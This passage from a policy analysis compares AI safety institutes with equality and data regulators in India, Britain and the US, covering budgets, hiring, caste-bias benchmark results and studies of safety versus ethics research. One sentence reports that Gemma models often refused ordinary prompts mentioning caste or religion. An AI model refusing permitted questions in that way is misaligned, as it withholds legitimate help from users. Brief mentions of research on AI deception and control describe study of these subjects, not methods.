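Most of this work is still research. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told Business Standard that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". Researchers have built datasets for measuring bias in the Indian context, so his complaint may be too strong if bias counts as safety, but it is fair for the severe risks that other institutes test for.

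### The bodies with legal powers

The Data Protection Board is India's nearest equivalent to the ICO. It enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The government formally established it on 13 November 2025, with posts for a chair and four other members. Almost six months later, MeitY was still inviting applications for all five posts, according to DPDP Wiki, an online guide to the law. Members serve two-year terms and depend on the government for reappointment, though the Board may have to investigate the government's own AI systems.

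The Board also has little law to enforce so far. The first phase of the Act brought in the Board, definitions and powers to make rules, while the second, a year later, dealt mainly with intermediaries that manage people's consent, according to Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025). Under the original timetable, most duties on companies start in May 2027. Organisations the government designates as especially significant will then have to appoint a data auditor and regularly assess the effects of their data use.

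India's sector regulators are older and already operating. The Reserve Bank of India supervises banks and other lenders, and in August 2025 it published its *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) on responsible AI in finance. The report does not bind banks, but the Reserve Bank can issue directions that do. The securities, telecoms and competition regulators also have powers over the companies in their fields, whether or not those companies use AI.

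The most forceful action has come from MeitY itself and addresses a present harm. In February 2026, it amended the rules for online platforms to require them to remove a deepfake within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

### The 2025 Guidelines and the groups that followed

In November 2025 MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee had drafted to connect these bodies. The committee adapted seven principles from the Reserve Bank's report. They include fairness and safety, but also "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation before caution when all else is equal.

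The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on data, consumers, information technology and crime covered many of the risks. It wanted regulators to govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Most new measures would be voluntary, although some could become compulsory as the industry matured.

It proposed three bodies to support the regulators. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute would supply technical knowledge. If the institute found that a popular model gave unfairly low credit scores to people from one caste, it could report this to the Governance Group. The group could agree on a response with the committee's advice, and the Reserve Bank could then apply it to lenders. Britain has no such process for turning a test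 result into action by a regulator.

The government changed the design when it set up the first of these bodies. The drafters had wanted the principal scientific adviser to chair the Governance Group, according to the law firm JSA (2025). In April 2026 MeitY instead created an AI Governance and Economic Group chaired by Vaishnaw (Construction World, *Government Constitutes AI Governance And Economic Group*). Its tasks include studying AI's effects on jobs, sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and planning the next decade of adoption.

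The group does not include the Reserve Bank, the Data Protection Board or the securities, telecoms and competition regulators, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In the lending example, the group would decide how to respond to the institute's finding without the regulator that would have to act on it. Members can still consult that regulator, but the Guidelines had promised something closer to joint decisions. MeitY also set up the expert committee and made its own most senior official the chair.

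#### The AI Impact Summit and the turn towards a law

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. A safety working group held a preparatory event on an "AI Safety Commons" for developing countries, according to CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*. But the summit's most measurable result inside the Indian government was more demand for AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked ministries to look for uses, and 62 ministries and departments identified 762 problems that AI might help solve.

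*Is India ready for AI?*, an opinion article in National Herald, objects that the summit moved attention from safety to development while the government had no accountability framework. The criticism is fair as far as binding rules are concerned. The government presents its data protection law, the Guidelines and the 13 projects as safeguards for public uses of AI, but most duties under the law have not taken effect, the Guidelines are largely voluntary and the projects are research.

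The government has since changed its mind about legislation. S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior official, wrote a foreword to the Guidelines, but by July 2026 he was saying that the time had probably come for a separate AI law. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that MeitY attributed the delay to those developments.

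### Caste bias and who could act on it

Caste bias is a useful test of India's arrangement because foreign developers and regulators may not look for it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) measured social bias in 11 language models by asking them questions about short passages. Some passages named a person's group, while others only hinted at it through characteristics people associate with the group.

Suppose a passage describes two job applicants, one from a family of priests and one from a family of drain cleaners, and the question is which is bad at mathematics. The passage contains no evidence about this, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ, the older benchmark that the test builds on, scores bias on such questions as the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. A model that gave 70 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite answers and 20 correct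 refusals to guess on 100 questions would score 0.60.

When passages only hinted at caste, open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a higher average score for caste bias than for any other kind of bias tested. Their caste scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Two closed models did better, with 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Naming the caste openly did not always solve the problem, as Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.48.

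When the passage did contain the answer, scores for hinted caste fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The models relied on stereotypes mostly when they lacked evidence. An employer's tool might therefore show little bias when comparing a strong applicant with a weak one, but more when comparing two applicants with similar records. The study used questions rather than real applications, so an investigator would still have to test the tool itself, for example by changing the surnames on identical CVs.

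*IndiCASA* (2025), another test, gives a less stark picture. It found high bias over disability across models, but its caste scores, which use a different scale, varied widely, from 17 for Gemma-3 1B to 33 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma models also often refused to answer prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly. A developer could mistake these refusals for fairness, which is a good reason to also test with prompts that only hint at caste or religion.

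If an Indian company builds a ranking tool on one of the more biased models, which body could act depends on who uses the tool.

| User of the model | Who could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A bank that scores borrowers | The Reserve Bank | It would have to turn broad principles into a specific demand |
| A public office that selects staff | The courts, since the constitution bans caste discrimination by the state | Applicants would have to discover the bias and sue |
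| A private employer that ranks applicants | No regulator has general powers over bias in hiring | Criminal law covers some deliberate exclusion, but nobody may have intended this bias |
| Any organisation that misuses applicants' personal data | The Data Protection Board | The Act protects data and does not ban biased results as such |

India has no body that, like Britain's EHRC, can investigate a private employer over any kind of discrimination. The National Commission for Scheduled Castes, a constitutional body that protects the groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, can look into complaints and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone.

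Regulators would find it even harder to act against the model's developer. Because the Guidelines do not regulate the underlying technology, a regulator would have to pursue each bank or employer separately, even though the fault is in a model they share. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could test that model and publish the result, but it could not order a correction.

### A wide remit or a postponed choice

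A supporter of joint work could see India as a success. India has not told its institute to ignore bias, and the same pillar funds both fairness certificates and penetration tests. With adequate staff, the institute could become one of the "holistic institutions" that Bristow and colleagues recommend.

But the institute can easily keep a wide remit while it mainly commissions research. It does not yet have to choose between keeping a developer's trust and giving a regulator evidence, because it has no enforcement role and its published mandate does not mention access to unreleased models. It also does not have to divide scarce testers between caste bias and biological weapons, because no funded project deals with biological weapons. India has put AI ethics and AI safety under one name but has so far done little of the testing for catastrophic risk that other governments created safety institutes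 to do.

The second reading, that India has postponed the choice, therefore fits the present facts better. MeitY's central position makes the delay easier, since one ministry can settle disputes privately. That position also creates a conflict of interest, because the Guidelines make economic growth the main goal for now, and the ministry pursuing that goal also chairs the coordinating group, hosts the institute and recruits the Data Protection Board.

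Parliament will have to make some of these decisions when it considers the planned law. It could give the institute a legal right to test models, require the institute to send its findings to regulators, and name a body responsible for addressing discrimination in private hiring. If the law dealt only with AI safety and deepfakes, a test could reveal caste bias against a rejected applicant, but no regulator would have to act on the result.

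## Whether the two kinds of body compete for money and staff

AISI receives £66 million a year to work on AI, nearly four times the entire budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). That gap doesn't show that AISI took money from the EHRC, which would require that both draw on the same funds and that the EHRC would have more money if AISI did not exist.

### British budgets

The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in both 2012 and early 2026. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this was originally the minimum the EHRC needed to carry out its legal functions, and that the body has since gained new ones, such as work on gender pay gap reporting. She expected a small cost-of-living increase in the following financial year.

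She described the freeze as a 35 per cent cut, which would mean the EHRC now needs about £26 million to buy what it could in 2012. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 45 per cent since then, which implies a loss of about 31 per cent. On either estimate, most of the loss came before AISI opened in November 2023, because the EHRC had by then gone 11 years without a funding increase, including during the steep inflation of 2022.

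The £17.1 million also has to cover all of the EHRC's work on equality and human rights, most of which doesn't involve software. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spends its whole budget on AI. Its *About* page, written before the move to the Cabinet Office, puts that budget at £66 million a year and the number of technical staff at more than 100. AISI also has over £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

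In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would fund the EHRC for seven years. The £120 million is a total, so its effect on AISI's yearly funding depends on how quickly AISI spends it. Over three years, for example, it would raise that funding to about £106 million a year.

The same announcement listed three other AI security projects, worth £295 million in total, on biological threats, cyber defence and weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of the money for the four projects goes to a rights regulator. The package did include £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which is closer to the concerns of people who work on present harms.

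In February 2024 the previous government announced £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills. Divided equally among the 13 or so regulators whose remits involve AI, that would be about £770,000 each.

Ofcom is much better equipped than the EHRC. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but did not say whether the two groups overlap. He said Ofcom was "resourced to meet" the challenge of rapid change. Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more money but worked within its budget.

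### American budgets

In the United States, the ethics regulator is far larger than the testing centre. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) spent $455 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The next year, its budget fell by 4.3 per cent before inflation and its staff fell by 11 per cent. For 2027 it has requested almost the same amount as it had in 2025, which would buy less after two years of inflation and pay for 177 fewer people.

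The EEOC's budget, like the EHRC's, covers discrimination of every kind. It divides enforcement spending by activity, such as investigation, mediation and litigation, and has no line for employers' use of AI. More money would not necessarily help a woman whom hiring software ranked too low, because the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has other priorities for 2027. She plans to concentrate on cases against diversity programmes and employers who favour foreign workers, and on religious liberty and some women's rights, including single-sex spaces and protection during pregnancy.

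The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faced a more direct threat to its staffing in April 2025, when its leaders tried to dismiss most of its employees. The plan immediately met a setback in court.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call, about an eighth of AISI's budget by ABC News' estimate. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

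| Body | Period | Money and staff | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | 2012 to early 2026 | £17.1 million a year | All equality and human rights work | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| Ofcom | February 2026 | About 100 technology experts and 60 AI specialists | Specialists only | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| AISI | Before the October 2026 increase | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | AI only | AI Security Institute |
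| EEOC | Fiscal 2025 | $455.0 million; 2,027 full-time posts | All job discrimination | EEOC |
| EEOC | Fiscal 2026 | $435.4 million; 1,803 full-time posts | All job discrimination | EEOC |
| EEOC | Fiscal 2027, requested | $455.5 million; 1,850 full-time posts | All job discrimination | EEOC |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | AI only | Roll Call |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 to 2032, proposed | $20 million a year | AI only | Roll Call |

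### Whether the money comes from the same place

AISI and the EHRC have been under different British government departments throughout AISI's time as a security institute, so no minister has had to choose between them within a single departmental budget. AISI was in DSIT, the former technology department, while the Office for Equality and Opportunity, which sponsors the EHRC, was in the Cabinet Office. The reorganisation that moved AISI into the Cabinet Office also moved the equality office to the housing and local government ministry, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The Treasury could still have cut funding for one to fund the other when it set budgets for the whole government.

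The ICO and Ofcom were closer to AISI in DSIT's budget. The department's memorandum for 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026) put spending on AI, Ofcom and the ICO under one heading, along with broadband and other digital programmes. Day-to-day spending under that heading rose from £88.3 million to £147.8 million in a year, and capital spending rose from £238.3 million to £451.1 million. The department could therefore spend more on AI without cutting a regulator's funding.

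But the increases don't show that the regulators gained. Most of the extra capital went to computing facilities and investments in AI companies, and a £17.3 million rise labelled "data protection" was almost entirely for digital inclusion and skills. The ICO and Ofcom, unlike the EHRC, raise much of their income from fees on the organisations they regulate, which protects them somewhat from a minister who prefers to fund AISI.

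That shared budget disappeared with the department. The culture ministry is now responsible for Ofcom's work on online safety. When the reorganisation was announced, nobody outside government knew which department would sponsor the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

The EHRC's budget had been frozen since 2012 and stayed frozen around 2023, when it should have changed if AISI's growth was squeezing it. Stephenson expected it to rise slightly just as AISI was about to receive its largest increase. In *Reform and renewal of the Equality and Human Rights Commission*, Ali and Pegram (2026) trace the EHRC's weakness to older causes, namely a decade of austerity and the EHRC's own management. Half its commissioners resigned in a crisis in 2009, and two years later government auditors accused it of mismanaging more than £2 million.

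Restoring the EHRC's 2012 spending power would cost about £9 million a year, or 14 per cent of AISI's budget before the latest increase. The government could have afforded this without cutting AISI's budget, so the freeze looks more like a choice about the EHRC than a consequence of AISI's costs. A critic could fairly reply that the neglect is worse because the sum is small.

In the United States, Congress normally funds the EEOC and NIST, which houses CAISI, through the same annual spending bill, which also covers the Justice Department and NASA. But the EEOC's funding fell by $19.6 million between 2025 and 2026, almost twice CAISI's entire budget. Even if all of CAISI's money had come from the EEOC, that would explain only about half the cut.

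Both bodies also faced the same drive to shrink the federal workforce. In February 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described a reported plan to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people still on probation, which usually lasts a year, so it threatened the AI Safety Institute, where most staff were new, more than older parts of NIST. These dismissals were planned, not confirmed, but it seems unlikely that an administration preparing to make deep cuts to the institute was cutting the EEOC to fund it.

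The EU budget funds the AI Office, while national governments fund their own market surveillance authorities and equality bodies. A new post in Brussels therefore takes no money directly from the Irish equality body, for example. Competition is more likely within each country, where a finance ministry could fund the new AI authority by holding down the budget of an existing rights body. Article 70 of the AI Act requires governments to give their AI authorities adequate money and staff, but this requirement does not extend to equality bodies.

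India has the clearest shared fund, the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, where a bias project can win funding instead of a security project. Fairness projects have done well there. The Data Protection Board's posts were still unfilled in spring 2026, so it had few staff for the safety institute to hire away.

#### What budget figures cannot show

Suppose that in 2023 the Treasury was willing to spend an extra £20 million a year on overseeing AI and considered giving £5 million of it to the EHRC, but decided to give it all to the new safety institute. The institute would have crowded out the EHRC, yet the EHRC's accounts would show £17.1 million, the same as if nobody had considered giving it more.

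Outsiders cannot see the Treasury's advice to ministers, so they have to compare regulators, which gives weaker evidence. If AISI had taken up the money available for AI oversight, Ofcom should have struggled as well, but it built up a large technical staff while AISI was growing. That makes a general shortage of money less likely. However, Parliament had also given Ofcom a major new job under the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom had a claim on money that the EHRC did not.

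### What AISI pays and how it hires

AISI wants to hire people who could work at a leading AI company, and some of its senior staff have worked at one. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

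Such people are expensive. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year. At the top of that range, 71 salaries would use up the EHRC's budget. The post was very senior, so its salary is weak evidence of what AISI pays a typical engineer.

Hiring speed matters as well as salary. The civil service normally has to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes time. AISI's candidates expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions to the competition requirement where the needs of the service justify them.

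In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for help, and together they developed "class approvals", which let AISI fill a small number of posts of an agreed type without open competition if it follows set conditions. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports regularly to the Commission, which publishes exceptions for more senior posts. After monitoring the pilot, the Commission allowed AISI more exceptions and extended the method to other organisations.

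The appointments are usually temporary. For example, the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) records a 24-month approval for AISI's head of testing. If AISI hired 20 people on such terms and renewed none, it would have to replace ten a year on average.

The special rules seem to have worked. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has brought top technical talent into government even though it pays less than companies. But its evidence is the Commission's own account, and neither source gives the acceptance rate for job offers or how long people stay.

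Copying these rules would not solve the EHRC's problem, because faster appointments are of little use if it cannot pay the salaries. It also needs different skills. To investigate a tool that ranks job applicants, it needs lawyers who know when a gap in selection rates is unlawful and a statistician who can measure the gap. An expert in how models write malicious code would help only if they could also examine hiring data.

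### Who hires from whom

If AISI were taking specialists from regulators, its staff should include people who used to work for them. According to AISI's own page, its technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and its policy and operations teams come from places such as Downing Street, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. No regulator is mentioned. This is only modest evidence, because AISI would naturally emphasise employers like OpenAI over regulators like Ofcom on a page meant to attract applicants.

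The regulators' testimony supports the same conclusion. When the committee asked what made AI hard to regulate, Stephenson talked about her frozen budget, and none of the three witnesses complained of losing staff to AISI. Public officials might be reluctant to make that complaint about another part of government, but Stephenson was willing to criticise how the government funded her own body.

Examples of staff moving between safety institutes and companies are easier to find, and they go in both directions. AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, where one of her successors had previously worked. ABC News reports other departures from the American centre but doesn't say where those people went.

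A few senior careers do not establish a pattern for engineers in their twenties and thirties. But AISI set its pay and hiring speed to compete with companies, and a regulator that wants machine learning engineers faces the same competition. Most likely, then, AISI and Ofcom both struggle to compete with companies for similar people, while the EHRC can barely afford to compete for them.

Ofcom is the regulator most likely to face some direct competition from AISI. Both want AI specialists, and both offer public service instead of a private-sector salary. Even if AISI never hired anyone from Ofcom, it could raise the pay these specialists expect. If Ofcom had to pay each of its 60 AI specialists £10,000 more a year to keep them, it would need another £600,000 a year.

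AISI could also increase the supply of staff to regulators. An engineer who would never have applied for an ordinary civil service job might spend two years at AISI, find they like public work and then move to a regulator. Records of each recruit's previous employer and each leaver's next one would show which effect is larger. The £120 million increase also makes it possible to test whether the two bodies compete, because if they do, Ofcom should take longer to fill its vacancies after a sudden wave of hiring at AISI.

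The two kinds of work can also compete for staff inside a single body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, but they call its technical staff its "most critical asset" and warn against spreading them too thinly. The same warning would apply if ministers made AISI responsible for bias again. An engineer who is sending matched CVs to a model to test it for bias can't also be testing whether it can hack into a bank, so AISI would need more engineers to do both, even if nobody moved between agencies.

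### Remedies so far

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has tried shared teams. The teams have pooled knowledge on subjects such as how algorithms process information and how online advertising works, according to Computer Weekly. Ofcom and the ICO also share an office, which makes informal help easier. These arrangements save members from having to learn everything separately, but do little for the EHRC, which is outside the forum. Nobody has published an estimate of how many extra investigations the teams made possible.

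Secondments would let the EHRC use an expert without paying for a permanent post. If an AISI engineer spent six months there building a test for ranking tools, the EHRC could keep using the test afterwards. But it would still need someone to maintain it, and AISI would lose six months of the engineer's work. The civil service has rules for secondments, which the Civil Service Commission counts as exceptions even when candidates have competed openly for them. There is little public evidence of secondments between AISI and the rights regulators.

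Money is easier to share than people. The government could support the joint work Stephenson wants by paying for three data scientists to divide their time among the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom. Britain's £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems supports the development of technology rather than a permanent team of public investigators.

Ali and Pegram recommend giving the EHRC multi-year budgets and defining "sufficient" funding more clearly. AISI already has long-term funding commitments. A regulator with only one year of funding would find it risky to offer a specialist a two-year appointment, as AISI does. The proposal came from interviews and a one-day workshop that the EHRC declined to attend, but it addresses an obstacle that secondments would not remove.

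America has a more established way to pool enforcement work. The EEOC pays state and local agencies to investigate discrimination complaints under work-sharing agreements. It kept spending on state, local and tribal programmes at $30 million in 2026 while its total budget fell, and has asked for $32 million in 2027. In principle, it could use the same method to pay a state agency with good data analysts to examine hiring software for several others. But under its present leadership, the EEOC has little reason to pay states to pursue the disparate impact complaints it has told its own staff to close.

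## Whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other

Trade-offs in attention are easier to test than those in funding. Researchers can change what people read and then ask what worries them, but they can rarely tell from a budget what a government would otherwise have paid for.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most careful test so far of whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses, as the displacement argument implies. Their three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

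Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

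| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines changed people's views about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In February they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

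The fall of 0.42 points in May narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). If it were real, it would be what critics of extinction talk fear. The June experiment was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a small rise, and its figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as May's is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans. A smaller drop is still possible, and no one has repeated the test with a British sample.

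Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news. By 2024 even the control group had been exposed to a year of stories about extinction, so any lasting effect of that coverage would already be present in every group. The experiment added extinction headlines without removing other news, whereas an editor who runs a story about rogue AI may drop one about a faulty benefits system. Comparing readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about immediate harms would come closer to that situation, and the experiment's design allows this comparison.

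Another weakness of ratings is that participants can give both kinds of harm a nine without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank risks, but their test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. Asking people to divide £100 between preventing biased hiring and preventing a rogue AI would be a harder test.

### Polls, students and experts

Several opinion polls about extinction risk from AI don't show how people weigh it against present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) collects polls that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. A voter can agree with that statement and still care more about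 losing her job to software, since it doesn't mention any present harm from AI.

Friedrich tested whether thinking about AI safety distracts students from AI ethics, in a four-week project for a course on AI governance in 2023. Students he prompted to think about AI safety were more supportive of work on AI ethics, and those who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other. This agrees with the February experiment, but a short student project adds little to a study of 10,800 people. The correlation could also exist because some people worry more in general.

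Forcing people to choose gives more informative answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent. The most common choices therefore included risks from both agendas. A single survey can't show whether the same experts would have chosen discrimination more often if nobody had talked about extinction.

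### Two research communities that seldom write together

Governments recruit AI researchers and ask them for advice, so what researchers attend to can affect policy directly. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then discarded matches that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

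Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms rather than ethics terms. A score of 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and is mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers, or 9.5 per cent of the total. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

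The study's co-authorship network links any two people who have written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 per cent join people in the same field. The published percentages imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join a researcher from each field. If people had paired up at random, about half the links would have been between the fields.

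The size of the gap depends partly on how authors with mixed records are counted. They make up about 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network, yet the percentages fit together only if every link has a safety or ethics researcher at each end. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned them to the nearer field. Leaving them out would make the two fields look further apart than they are.

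A small share of authors lie on most of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, but most of this concentration has nothing to do with a rift between the two fields. The 1 per cent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, lie on 58 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent, because prolific authors connect nearly everybody in a co-authorship network like this one.

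The distance between the safety and ethics groups is better evidence of a rift. Chains of up to five links connect only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random.

Co-authorship patterns can show that two fields are separate, but not whether they compete. Dentists rarely write papers with heart surgeons, yet this is not evidence that dentistry takes money from cardiology, and people who publish together can still be rivals for the same grant. Whether safety research crowds out ethics research depends on how large ethics research would have been if safety research had stayed small. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that most papers in each field leave the other aside does not settle this either.

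#### Growth in both fields

Changes over time are more relevant. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, but ethics research nearly quadrupled over the period and slightly increased its share of the total. The strongest evidence that safety displaced ethics comes from the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers. However, a subject's share can fall simply because other subjects grow faster. Safety accounted for fewer than one in ten of the papers that these conferences added after 2020,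 so most of the fall must have come from growth in ordinary machine learning research.

Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics and turned attention away from racism. Their data support the narrower claim that the growth of safety research brought little new work on racism. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. The share that mentioned any harm to people or social groups stayed at about 11 per cent while the field grew more than thirtyfold. This growth did not obviously reduce work on racism. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year, though only in step with ethics research as a whole.

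These conferences also publish little research on catastrophic risk. Only 28 safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by AI or methods for controlling AI. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers concerned how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. If safety research did displace ethics papers, most of the places went to technical work on language models rather than predictions of extinction.

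### A fixed pool or a spillover

Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) describes two ways attention to AI's risks could shift. If the total is fixed, ethics loses any attention that safety gains. Alternatively, interest in safety could spill over to ethics by making people care more about the effects of AI in general. If newspapers gave AI's risks 100 pages a month and safety's share grew from 20 pages to 40, a fixed total would cut the space for ethics from 80 pages to 60. If spillover raised the total to 140, ethics would have 100.

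Häggström considers it an open empirical question whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. He cites two early studies that tentatively suggest it increases it instead. One is Friedrich's, and the other found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially during 2023, after the open letters about extinction. He accepts that neither is conclusive, since interest in AI was growing for many other reasons that year.

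He also expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but concluded that such demands come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He acknowledges that his own work is mostly on the safety side, and his evidence is a reading of the literature and conversations with colleagues. Even if he is right, the imbalance doesn't show that the complaint is false. In 2023 a British prime minister was listening to people worried about extinction, and a group that already has attention has little reason to ask its rivals to stop talking.

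Selective quotation has made the dispute look worse. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström criticises Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for omitting that second statement. Silva and Oduro omit it too, but they also quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". His remark is harder to reconcile with Häggström's picture of a one-sided quarrel.

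Häggström argues that people disagree about how much attention extinction risk deserves because they disagree about whether the risk is real. Those who think it imaginary will regard even a little attention as wasted, while anyone who thinks extinction likely will see a request for silence as dangerous. Counting headlines or papers could not reconcile them, because it would not show whether the risk is real.

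He would like both camps to unite against a third, the "accelerationists", who mainly fear that caution will slow AI down. If attention is limited, safety and ethics may both be losing it to economic growth, a possibility people tend to overlook when they think of the two as competing for a fixed pool.

### Newspapers, parliaments and summits

The AI summits fit this third possibility fairly well. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five workstreams for the 2025 Paris summit: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and one that combined safety with trust and security. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) concludes that innovation and geopolitical competition eclipsed the earlier debate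 on both safety and ethics. Workers and culture did gain a place in Paris as safety lost prominence, but discrimination did not get its own workstream.

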